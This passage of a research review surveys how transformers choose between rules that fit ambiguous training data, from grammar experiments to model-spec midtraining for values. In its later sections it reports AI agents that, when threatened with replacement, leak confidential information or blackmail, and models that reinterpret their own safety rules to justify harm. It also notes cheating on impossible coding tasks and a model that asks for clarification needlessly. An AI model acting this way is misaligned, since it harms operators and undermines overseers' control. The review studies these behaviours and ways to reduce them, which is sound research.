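| Tense inflection | My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. |

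*Example sentences from Qin and colleagues.*

In the sentence about the dogs, the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules move it. In the disambiguating sentence, a relative clause with its own auxiliary (*who doesn't sing*) comes between the subject and the main verb, so the rules move different words. A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on such sentences, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. A model that guessed among the four auxiliaries would score about 25%.

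Most of these experiments use data from *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). In half of the 100,000 training examples, the model must turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it must repeat the statement unchanged. The statements to repeat include some with subjects like "the unicorn who doesn't sing", but training never shows how to turn these into questions.

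McCoy, Frank and Linzen searched a limited range of training settings and seeds and found none that led an ordinary network to adopt the hierarchical rule across tasks, which suggested that ordinary networks never would. A network with a built-in tree structure did adopt the rule, but it needed a correct parse of every sentence.

### A late switch between two rules

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that small transformers could switch to the hierarchical rule when training continued far beyond the point where accuracy on familiar sentence types stopped improving, an effect it calls structural grokking. The common practice of stopping training when that accuracy levels off hides the switch. In experiments with ten seeds at each depth, transformers of intermediate depth generalized better than very shallow or very deep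 ones.

A late switch is also possible with brackets, though it's far from the usual result. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes transformers trained to classify bracket sequences with data that fits two rules. One rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires them to nest properly. Models could settle on the counting rule as soon as they had learned the training data. Those that settled on the nesting rule often did so long afterwards, and only three followed it completely.

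The successful and unsuccessful studies differed in how they computed the loss as well as in training length. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) noticed that the unsuccessful studies had computed it only on the model's output, while Murty's group had computed it on every token, including the original statement. Ahuja's group compared five training objectives, with five seeds each, on up to five tasks. Only predicting every token gave high scores on all the tasks. On question formation, it averaged about 76%, with some seeds at 100%. The best output-only setting they found for that task averaged 60%, with three of five seeds at 100%.

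This difference could matter for fine-tuning, because the SFT loss also covers only the response. It matters less for models that already know a language, as the experiments on pretrained models below show.

Ahuja's group also examined a model partway through training, at step 15,000, when it scored about 30% on the disambiguating test. They searched for subsets of its attention heads (the components that move information between words) that consistently followed one rule. The search could switch heads off but not change any weights. One subset scored 100% on the test and another scored 0%, while both still handled familiar sentences. The same search failed on randomly initialized networks, so the search itself had not created the rules.

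Both subsets persisted through the rest of training, even as the whole model moved towards the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added disambiguating examples to the training data, the linear subset disappeared. So a model trained only on ambiguous data can change its behaviour without losing the rule it followed before. However, the researchers found neither subset in models with only one attention head per layer. Those models still generalized fairly well, so competing subnetworks can't be the whole explanation.

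Why would a transformer favour the hierarchical rule at all? Ahuja's group suggest that it is the simpler description of the full data. They wrote a grammar for each rule on a simplified agreement task and scored it by

$$\log P(G \mid D) = \log P(D \mid G) + \log P(G) + \text{constant}$$

The prior $P(G)$ is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and the likelihood $P(D \mid G)$ measures how well the grammar predicts the sentences. On a varied dataset with 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fitted slightly better, with a log likelihood of −616 against −639 for the hierarchical grammar. But it had 63 production rules against 38, and its log prior was −619 against −367. The sum of log prior and log likelihood was therefore 229 higher for the hierarchical grammar. On a dataset with only 12 sentence types, its lead over the linear grammar was just 17, and a crude grammar that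 allows any word type to follow any other scored higher than both.

The group report that transformers tended to generalize hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar had the better score, though the main comparison covers only these two datasets. Qin and colleagues object that simplicity doesn't explain why models learn the hierarchical rule late, or why models trained on the same data from different seeds learn different rules. They argue instead that different parts of the training data favour different rules.

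### Complexity, diversity and the timing of the switch

Qin's group trained six-layer transformers on questions and four-layer ones on tense, using 50 seeds per main condition and 300,000 steps per run. With the original question data, every run mastered the familiar sentences but also scored 0% on the disambiguating test for a time, just after its training loss levelled off. Scores then began to rise, but many runs swung widely between the two rules, and some were still swinging at the end, even though the learning rate fell throughout.

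To find the cause, the group varied the sentences that the model only had to repeat and kept the questions the same. They call a dataset more complex if it has more centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as in *my unicorn who doesn't sing does move*. In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end. A model can usually predict the verb of a right-branching sentence from the word just before it. In a centre-embedded sentence, it has to keep track of which subject belongs to which verb, which it can do more efficiently with a tree structure.

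When none of the sentences to repeat were centre-embedded, all 50 models, each trained with a different random seed, failed to learn the hierarchical rule. Models strongly favoured the rule when all the sentences to repeat were centre-embedded. These sentences changed which solution best suited the model as a whole, but they weren't disambiguating examples in the usual sense because none of them showed how to form a question.

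In the tense task, the researchers could include centre-embedded sentences among the ambiguous examples by making the subject and the distracting noun both singular or both plural. When 5% of the examples were centre-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose towards 50%, most seeds followed the hierarchical rule on both sentence types.

When models had 50,000 centre-embedded sentences to repeat, replacing 1% of them with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely. Training on 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded sentences reliably led to the linear rule, but with only right-branching sentences, models were at about 25%, which is what guessing would give.

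In these mixtures, runs that finished between 0% and 100% had usually been oscillating. When 10% of the sentences to repeat were right-branching, some runs were stable at 0% and others at 100%, even though they used the same dataset and differed only in seed. A developer who trained one model on that mixture and found it at 100% would not know from that result that another run could end at 0%.

Diversity has a separate role. Qin's group measured it as the number of distinct syntax trees among the sentences to repeat, so changing only the vocabulary adds nothing. Using centre-embedded sentences throughout, they found three ranges:

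- With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable but the model learned no general rule. It formed questions correctly from sentence structures it had seen and guessed on very different ones.
- With 5 to 20 trees, test accuracy oscillated.
- With 50 or more trees, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

They then repeated the experiment with the mixture that favours the linear rule, varying the trees only within its 1% of centre-embedded sentences. The same three ranges appeared, except that high diversity now led to the linear rule. Diversity therefore affects whether a model commits to any general rule, and complexity affects which one, so more variety alone would not have corrected a model learning the wrong rule.

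This also explains part of the disagreement over timing. According to Qin and colleagues, a model learns one of the rules early when the data consistently favours it, and switches late when subsets of the data favour different rules. Models with the same architecture, trained on the same ambiguous questions, can therefore adopt the intended rule early, late or never. But these are small models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to larger models or to training on many tasks.

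### What pretraining changes

All the models so far started from random weights. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on the same kind of ambiguous data. They used T5 and BART, which are designed to turn one text into another, and multilingual versions of both, and compared them with small networks trained from scratch.

On English questions, the networks trained from scratch moved the correct auxiliary in 7% to 11% of the disambiguating cases. Among the pretrained models, T5 moved it in 87%, BART in 96%, multilingual T5 in 99% and multilingual BART in only 59%. On a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, three of the four pretrained models scored 100% in English and multilingual BART scored 80%. The networks trained from scratch had learned the linear rule, which almost all their errors followed.

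Fine-tuning used a loss on the output alone, which had often failed in the models that Ahuja's group trained from scratch. Pretraining evidently made up for this and also sped up learning. The pretrained models handled familiar sentences almost perfectly after a fraction of an epoch, while those trained from scratch needed 15 to 20 epochs. In terms of the Bayesian calculation, pretraining had changed the prior odds before fine-tuning on the ambiguous data began.

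Warstadt and colleagues, whose scoring method came up earlier, studied how much pretraining that takes. Their test set, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, which gives 20 ambiguous tasks. In one, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in *-ing* and contains the word *the*, and every sentence labelled 0 has neither. The test sentences have one feature without the other.

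The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels:

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the sentences that the model labels 1 and 0 in agreement with the linguistic rule, and $FP$ and $FN$ count those it labels 1 and 0 in conflict with it. If the two classes are equally large and the model gets a share $p$ of each right, the score is $2p - 1$. A score of 0.5 then means that 75% of the model's answers follow the linguistic rule.

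The group pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They added the public RoBERTa-base model, which they estimated was trained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each of the 13 models 267 times, covering every task, three learning rates and four amounts of disambiguating data.

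With purely ambiguous data, only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and even it followed the surface feature much of the time. It was the only model that usually relied on grammar when the word *the* also predicted the label perfectly. Among surface features, the models relied little on sentence length but strongly favoured title case (a capital letter on every word) over any linguistic feature.

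Replacing part of the training data with disambiguating examples, which the group call inoculation, showed how strong each preference was. They tried 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%:

| Pretraining text | Where linguistic answers began to overtake surface ones |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | The change was never complete, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
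| About 30 billion words | Already under way at 0% |

*Overall pattern across the 20 tasks tested by Warstadt and colleagues.*

For one typical task, which paired irregular past-tense verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating examples out of 10,000. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. This fits the Bayesian picture, in which a learner with better prior odds needs less evidence. The experiment didn't vary the number of disambiguating examples separately from their share of the data, so it doesn't show which of the two matters.

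The bracketed word "eventually" in the title of their paper refers to pretraining. Fine-tuning lasted five epochs, and longer fine-tuning had been no more effective in pilot runs. The paper is therefore evidence that more pretraining text can change which rule a model adopts, but it doesn't support the idea that a model will switch to the better rule if developers fine-tune it for longer on ambiguous data.

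### Representing a feature and using it

Most models did almost perfectly on the unambiguous control tasks in MSGS, including models pretrained on just 1 million words, though two of the four linguistic features needed about 100 million. A general preference for linguistic features appeared only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the extra pretraining went into learning which features to use, since the models could already represent them. RoBERTa-base's pretraining text also came from more varied sources than the other models', so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

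MSGS remained in use as a test of this preference. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to pretrain models on small amounts of text. The organizers released MSGS as a hidden test two weeks before the results deadline so that entrants could not tailor their models to it.

A feature that a model represents may still be hard to use. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that Lovering and colleagues (2021) found two things that predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model: how easily a simple method can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for it. When the data is perfectly ambiguous, the evidence for each feature is equal, so ease of extraction determines which has more influence.

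In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (October 2026) tested a related idea on facts. They took relations that a model already knew, such as the continent a place belongs to, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on examples such as one pairing Paris with "crab", presented as details from a novel, without mentioning continents. They checked whether the model would also give "crab" for Munich.

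Every model learned its training examples perfectly, which it could have done by memorizing a label for each place. Whether it did more than memorize depended strongly on how the original model stored the relation. Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to read the continent from the model's representation of each place. They scored the probe only on places it had not seen.

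Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with later generalization at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the relation, how many answers and training examples the relation had, and how common its subjects were in pretraining text. Recall correlated less strongly with generalization, at 0.63 to 0.74, and at 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. When a fine-tuned model gave a wrong label, that label was among the probe's top three guesses more often than among the original model's own top three.

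A model can therefore state a fact reliably and still not generalize from it, much as the small RoBERTa models could detect a grammatical feature without using it. But the result is a correlation, because Mehri and Schütze did not make a relation more linear and test whether it then generalized better. Their experiment also compares a shared structure with memorized pairs, whereas MSGS compares two general rules.

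Grammar may be a favourable case because language models may store grammaticality in an easily readable form. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect errors in one grammatical construction usually work on others too. The share of successful probes fell by only 2% to 4% on average when tests on a probe's own construction were left out, although probes were more accurate on the construction they had been trained on. If models do store grammaticality this way, that may partly explain why pretrained models pick grammatical rules so readily. Nobody has shown that honesty is as easy to read, or that how easily a value can be read would predict whether fine-tuning brings it out.

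### Delays during pretraining

Pretraining can also have delays. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for them in models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters. Pretraining has no natural division into training and test questions, so they built one from pairs of sentences such as *Paula references Robert* and *Paula reference Robert*. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They counted a pair as exposed if the short phrase containing the difference (*Paula references* or *Paula reference*) appeared word for word in the pretraining text.

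They defined the delay as the gap between the first checkpoints at which accuracy on each group reached a threshold $\tau$, which they set at 80%:

$$\Delta t(\tau) = t_{\text{unexposed}}(\tau) - t_{\text{exposed}}(\tau)$$

In the 60-million-parameter model, the exposed pairs reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps before the unexposed ones, depending on the construction and the seed. The run lasted 2,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, so the gaps are sizeable but only roughly measured. Randomly dividing the same pairs into groups of the same size did not usually produce such a gap.

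The paper describes the delay in five constructions, but five out of six is a fairer summary. Of 67 sets of sentence pairs, 19 were too easy to show a delay and 27 never reached 80%. Six remained after further checks, and the group left one out of the main analysis because it showed no delay. Phrases that appear in the text probably also contain more common words than phrases that do not, and random groups of equal size don't rule out word frequency as a cause.

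"Unexposed" also has a narrow meaning here. As Muckatira's group point out, the model may have seen the same grammatical rule many times with other words. They found that models can become competent with familiar phrases before new ones. This is delayed generalization, but they did not test whether models switch between two rules that fit the same data.

There is some evidence of delays in larger models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that saw most of its training text only once. Different groups of training examples reached a stable low loss at different times, and accuracy on related benchmark questions rose later. The delay was longer for groups that the model had learned later. Li, Fan and Zhou call this local grokking because the change did not happen across the whole model at once. However,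 they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, and Muckatira's group object that this makes it unclear how much of the delay comes from pretraining.

### The order of pretraining data

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues showed in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (July 2026) that the order of pretraining can affect later fine-tuning, as well as the amount. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of five symbols. The model had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a new string, depending on the examples given just before that string.

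A balanced curriculum mixed the two tasks equally throughout. An imbalanced one started with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an equal mix. All 100 seeds generalized with the imbalanced curriculum, compared with 22 of 100 with the balanced one. The other 78 reached a low training loss but never reached high accuracy on new strings during the run.

The group then fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks and keep doing the other, using only seeds that had generalized. Models from the balanced curriculum also refused much of the task they were supposed to keep, mainly early in fine-tuning, while models from the imbalanced curriculum rarely did. This is probably because the balanced models used the same components for both tasks, which made the tasks harder to change separately. Disabling attention in the second layer cut the balanced models' accuracy to 52% on one task and 43%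 on the other. In the imbalanced models, it cut accuracy to 2% on one task and left the other at 99%.

In a second experiment, the models learned an artificial language of short biographies with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Both curricula contained similar amounts of rule-breaking text, but one kept it at 40% of the data throughout, while the other raised it from 5% to 80%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on rule-following text only. Afterward, models from both curricula almost never broke a rule when writing freely. But when given prompts designed to trigger a specific rule, models from the constant 40% curriculum still gave noticeably more probability to rule-breaking answers than the other models did.

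This is evidence for the kind of path dependence that matters to developers. Deliberately changing the order of earlier data changed what the same fine-tuning achieved, and the difference did not show in ordinary samples of the model's writing. But the models were tiny and the rules were arbitrary, and Bruijns and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs in large models.

### From grammar to values

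A transformer can switch late from one general rule to another, so a late switch between honesty and agreeableness is possible in principle. This does not show that such a switch is likely in fine-tuning. The clear cases of structural grokking come from small models that start from random weights, and the question models went through their 100,000 examples about 24 times. The pretrained models in these studies mostly showed a preference they had acquired before fine-tuning.

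The preference for the hierarchical rule also has a source in pretraining text that a preference for one value over another may lack. Almost every English sentence in that text obeys the rule, and a model that ignored it would predict many words badly. The writers' behaviour is much less uniform, since some correct mistakes and others flatter. There is no comparable reason to expect more pretraining on ordinary text to make a model favour honesty over agreeableness, even if it makes the model better at representing both.

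Scores are also harder to interpret for values, because a model may be honest on some topics and not on others, while a stable model in the question task usually follows one rule everywhere. The closest parallel in grammar is the models that Qin's group trained on low-diversity data, which used the right rule only on sentence structures similar to those they had seen in training.

Perhaps the most useful lesson for developers is that changing the sentences the model only had to repeat moved models from one rule to the other. Those sentences never showed how to form a question from the disputed kind of sentence. The equivalent for the honesty example would be to keep the 1,000 conversations and change what the model reads alongside or before them. Midtraining on documents about a value is an attempt to do this, and testing whether it works requires experiments on values themselves.

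## Experiments with data that fits two values

In similar experiments with values, some researchers show an already trained model a user's ambiguous choices in a prompt and ask it to predict the next choice. Others train a model on documents about a value, then fine-tune it on examples that fit that value and at least one other. Most of these studies test each model only at the end of training, so they give much more evidence about which value a model adopts than about when it adopts it.

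### Values and styles in a prompt

To build the Deep Value Benchmark, mentioned earlier for its average score of 0.30, Ashkinaze and colleagues combined eleven values with 20 pairs of opposite styles. Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as avoiding harm and making up for past wrongs. The other five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition. They chose the styles partly from crowdworkers' ratings, looking for shallow preferences where neither option seemed clearly better.

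In one item, a user picks between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. One adapts to its user and avoids harming people, while the other always works the same way and corrects its past errors. The user picks the adaptive, harm-avoiding tool every time. In the disambiguating test, the model has to predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding tool that never adapts or an error-correcting tool that does.

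The share of predictions that followed the value was below chance for all nine models, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Seeing more of the user's choices did not raise the average share, which was 0.31 with 5 examples and 0.30 with either 20 or 40. The Bayesian calculation predicts this lack of improvement for perfectly ambiguous data.

Larger models did no better. In five comparisons between models of the same family, the smaller model followed the value more often in three, and the differences averaged only 0.07. Explicitly telling models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 0.33, still well below chance. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the styles.

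A low score may reflect a reasonable prediction, since someone who has chosen the adaptive tool 40 times may simply like adaptive tools. Ashkinaze's group accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable. People could predict 91% of a user's choices when the group told them the user's values, and models also did well when told which values the options represented. The difficulty therefore seems to be working out the value from the choices.

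The score varied more with the value than with the setting or the number of examples. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The benchmark also involves no training, so a model cannot switch from one generalization to the other.

### Two sets of documents, one set of cheeses

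A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. In model spec midtraining, developers train a model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec before fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Li and colleagues used the cheese example from earlier to test whether such documents could determine which value a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations.

They wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One attributed them to a preference for affordable and accessible things, and the other to a preference for things associated with American culture. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese.

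The model that had trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas that the cheese chats did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The model that had trained on the pro-America documents expressed more pro-America opinions on economic and cultural questions.

Control models fine-tuned on general instruction data after the documents, without the cheese chats, showed the values less strongly. So the cheese chats strengthened the value even though they could not have determined which value it was.

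Bayes' rule suggests how this could happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the affordability documents a model has a 30% chance of favouring affordable things in general, a 3% chance of favouring American things, a 7% chance of liking only these particular cheeses, and a 60% chance of having no settled preference. A model with no preference would make each demonstrated choice only half the time, so ten examples make that possibility about a thousand times less likely relative to the others. The chance of a general preference for affordability rises to about 75%. It is still ten times as likely as a preference for American things, because the examples fit both equally well. This illustrates how ambiguous data can strengthen a value that the documents have already made more likely.

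Without such documents, it may be hard to predict how a trivial preference will generalize. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, called "coastal" and "southern", fine-tuned on different preferences for sports teams. Their answers to nine political questions shifted, but it is unclear why they shifted in the ways they did.

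The cheese result is good evidence that text given to a model before fine-tuning can determine which of two values it adopts, but weaker evidence about values that govern behaviour. Half of the test consists of political opinions, which a model can express without acting on them, and the model gives up nothing by choosing a cheaper coat in a chat.

### A more realistic test

Li's group also used a test in which a value conflicts with a model's apparent interests. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. The spec for this experiment explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning data consisted of simple one-turn conversations that followed the spec.

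The data is ambiguous because good behaviour in short conversations is consistent with both good behaviour everywhere and good behaviour only in short conversations. The researchers did not deliberately create this ambiguity.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

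*Average rate of harmful actions in the tests by Li and colleagues.*

Midtraining alone and fine-tuning alone both fell well short of the combined result. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on conversations without written reasoning also did better than fine-tuning on conversations with reasoning but no midtraining. These comparisons used four seeds, as the cheese experiment did.

The group then varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the midtraining at 41 million tokens. Midtraining helped at every dataset size. On Qwen2.5-32B, models with midtraining needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data for a comparable result. On Qwen3-32B, they needed about 60 times less for conversations without written reasoning and 10 times less for conversations with it.

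Fine-tuning alone caught up in one case: with written reasoning and the largest datasets, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without midtraining. The test can't distinguish models that both score near zero, so midtraining might still have made a difference in harder situations. Li and colleagues suggest that midtraining's benefit may not last through reasoning training that uses much more computing power. The whole sweep used a single seed, so the error bands show variation across tests but not across repeated runs.

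The sweep compares the final results of training on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show when during training a model adopts the value. A model that adopts it only when trained on 80,000 examples might have done so late in that run, or early because the larger dataset was more informative from the start. Telling these apart would require checkpoints within each run.

A further experiment compared three specs with the same five rules. One listed only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added many detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions and what the group call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with the plain rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. A model can evidently learn the wording of a rule and still apply it in a way its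 writers did not intend, and explanations may make that less likely.

### OpenAI's weaker results

Earlier work had suggested that documents about AI behaviour could have a lasting effect even without matching demonstrations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. On questions with one good and one bad action, that model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the added documents. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

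Part of the difference survived ordinary fine-tuning and preference tuning. When the models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 9% and 34%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, which made midtraining seem practical.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems behaved well. A second trained on the same number of documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and a third skipped this step. All three then had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

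The three models still ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice's group, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study. The differences were even smaller on questions that had no matching documents.

The effect mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. Whether the model had read about good or bad AI behaviour made little difference in most of the chat tests, which included deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations. On a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model that had read about bad behaviour did better. On tests where models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, the three averages did not differ significantly.

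Models trained on either set of documents did at least as well on every chat test as models trained on no documents. OpenAI suggest that training on text about alignment may make the topic more salient to a model, however the AI systems in the text behave. If so, the benefit did not come from adopting the values the documents portrayed.

The blackmail test is an exception, because the documents had some of the expected effect. The model trained on documents about good behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about bad behaviour, and both did substantially better than the model trained on neither. Of the tests, this one is the most similar to the email-agent scenario used by Li's group. In both, the model is threatened with replacement, and both come from the same earlier research.

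### The Gemini 3 Flash follow-up

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported trying Li's approach on a larger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote documents describing a world in which Gemini had certain good traits, and chats in which it demonstrated them. The chats were single-turn and contained difficult requests for advice. The tests included conversations with a simulated client who had delusions, tasks in which breaking a rule would improve performance, and five-turn conversations with another model that tried to provoke a violation.

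Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all four safety tests, by amounts the team describe as mild to significant. Midtraining improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. But the team spent weeks on midtraining before it worked, and early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. They ran few controlled comparisons of their changes, so it is unclear which ones helped.

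Their first midtrained models could list the intended traits more reliably, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Similarly, in the dispatch experiments by Baines's group, models endorsed a charter but did not follow it in their choices. The midtraining results provide little evidence about whether models learn to describe a value before they learn to act on it within a single run, because the team were comparing successive versions of their training method.

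One team tried to teach a model "appropriate agency" by writing chats in which the user's request was unclear and the model asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but together they fitted both "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask". The model learned to ask for clarification even when asked what 1 + 1 was.

The Google DeepMind team found that mixing in ordinary chats helped by keeping the synthetic examples from dominating the training data. For the clarification problem, ordinary chats would include clear questions with direct answers, which help show which value is intended. The team also built a tool that looks for patterns across a dataset, since nobody could have found this problem by checking examples one at a time.

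A model can also learn both the intended behaviour and an unwanted surface pattern from the same examples, and a test for the behaviour may miss the pattern. When the researchers removed chats that opened by validating the user's emotions from the training data, the share of the model's replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its tendency to confirm delusions stayed about the same.

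### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably that Li's group and Google DeepMind followed the documents with demonstrations of the same values, while OpenAI followed them with mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI's model therefore most resembles the midtraining-only condition in Li's study, which was also much less effective than midtraining followed by demonstrations. In the cheese experiment, too, the documents had their full effect only after fine-tuning on relevant examples. OpenAI's result is consistent with Li's, but it is a reason to doubt that documents alone will produce a robust value.

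The amount of text is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI suggest that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, but Li's group used only 41 million in their sweep. The content of the documents may matter more. Li's specs explained why a model should behave in a certain way, while OpenAI used fictional scenarios in which AI systems chose one action or another. Li's agentic test was also close in subject to its spec, which dealt directly with fear of replacement, although the test looked very different from the fine-tuning conversations.

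Reinforcement learning may also be part of the explanation. Baines and colleagues tried both SFT and reinforcement learning on their ambiguous dispatch task. With SFT, midtraining on documents about the charter increased charter-following by 34% over a control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and both the midtrained model and the control came to prefer the cheaper crew.

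The training method may matter when the data fits both rules because the model learns from demonstrated answers in SFT and from its own successful attempts in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen whichever rule already produces correct answers most reliably. Comparing prices could be easier than applying several clauses of a charter in the right order. The effect would be similar to gradient starvation, but Baines's group did not test this explanation.

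The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the setup. With written reasoning, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage that shrank only slightly over 256 steps. Baines and colleagues also cite *Teaching Claude why* (2026), in which Anthropic researchers reported that improvements from documents about a constitution can persist through later reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning does not always erase what a model learned in midtraining.

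Real training data is also rarely as ambiguous as the data in these experiments. In the dispatch experiments, a few disambiguating examples undid the effect of the charter documents, and a few also weakened the effect of documents about profit-maximizing dispatchers. A model that had read the profit documents chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time after purely ambiguous fine-tuning, but only 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter. A mixture with 10% of examples favouring each side also removed most of the effect of the documents.

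These results fit the idea that documents change a model's prior odds, which a modest amount of direct evidence can outweigh. A large training pipeline could easily contain a few hundred examples that unintentionally reward being agreeable over being honest. But the invented setting gave the models little other reason to follow the charter.

Baines's group also tested rules that the demonstrations didn't cover. Seven clauses in their charter can decide which crew gets a voyage, and two of them never determined the answer in fine-tuning. Midtraining raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions. Part of midtraining's effect may therefore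 come from demonstrations in the documents.

The starting model could also matter. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that unrelated fine-tuning removed most of the effect of documents about compassion, unlike Tice's group. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that training order may explain the difference, because they added their documents to a model that could already follow instructions, while Tice's group added theirs before instruction tuning. The Google DeepMind team also suspect that starting from a pretrained model helped them avoid damaging the final model's chat abilities.

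The choice of pretraining checkpoint can also change the result. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints of a model measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer. The direction of the effect changed repeatedly over pretraining. If value fine-tuning is similarly sensitive, two teams that train different checkpoints on the same documents and demonstrations could get different results.

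### Predicting which other values change

Developers might try to use the original model to predict how a value will generalize before fine-tuning. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one value changes how often it follows others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time.

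The experiments used both SFT and DPO. The DPO data had 4,000 preference pairs per value, limited to pairs in which one response clearly followed the value more than the other. Public datasets had enough such pairs for 49 of the 66 values. The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which the models had to choose between an action that fit one value and a different action that fit another.

Let $a$ be how well the original model follows value $v_2$ on these scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ how well it does so after training on value $v_1$. The effect of $v_1$ on $v_2$ is

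$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

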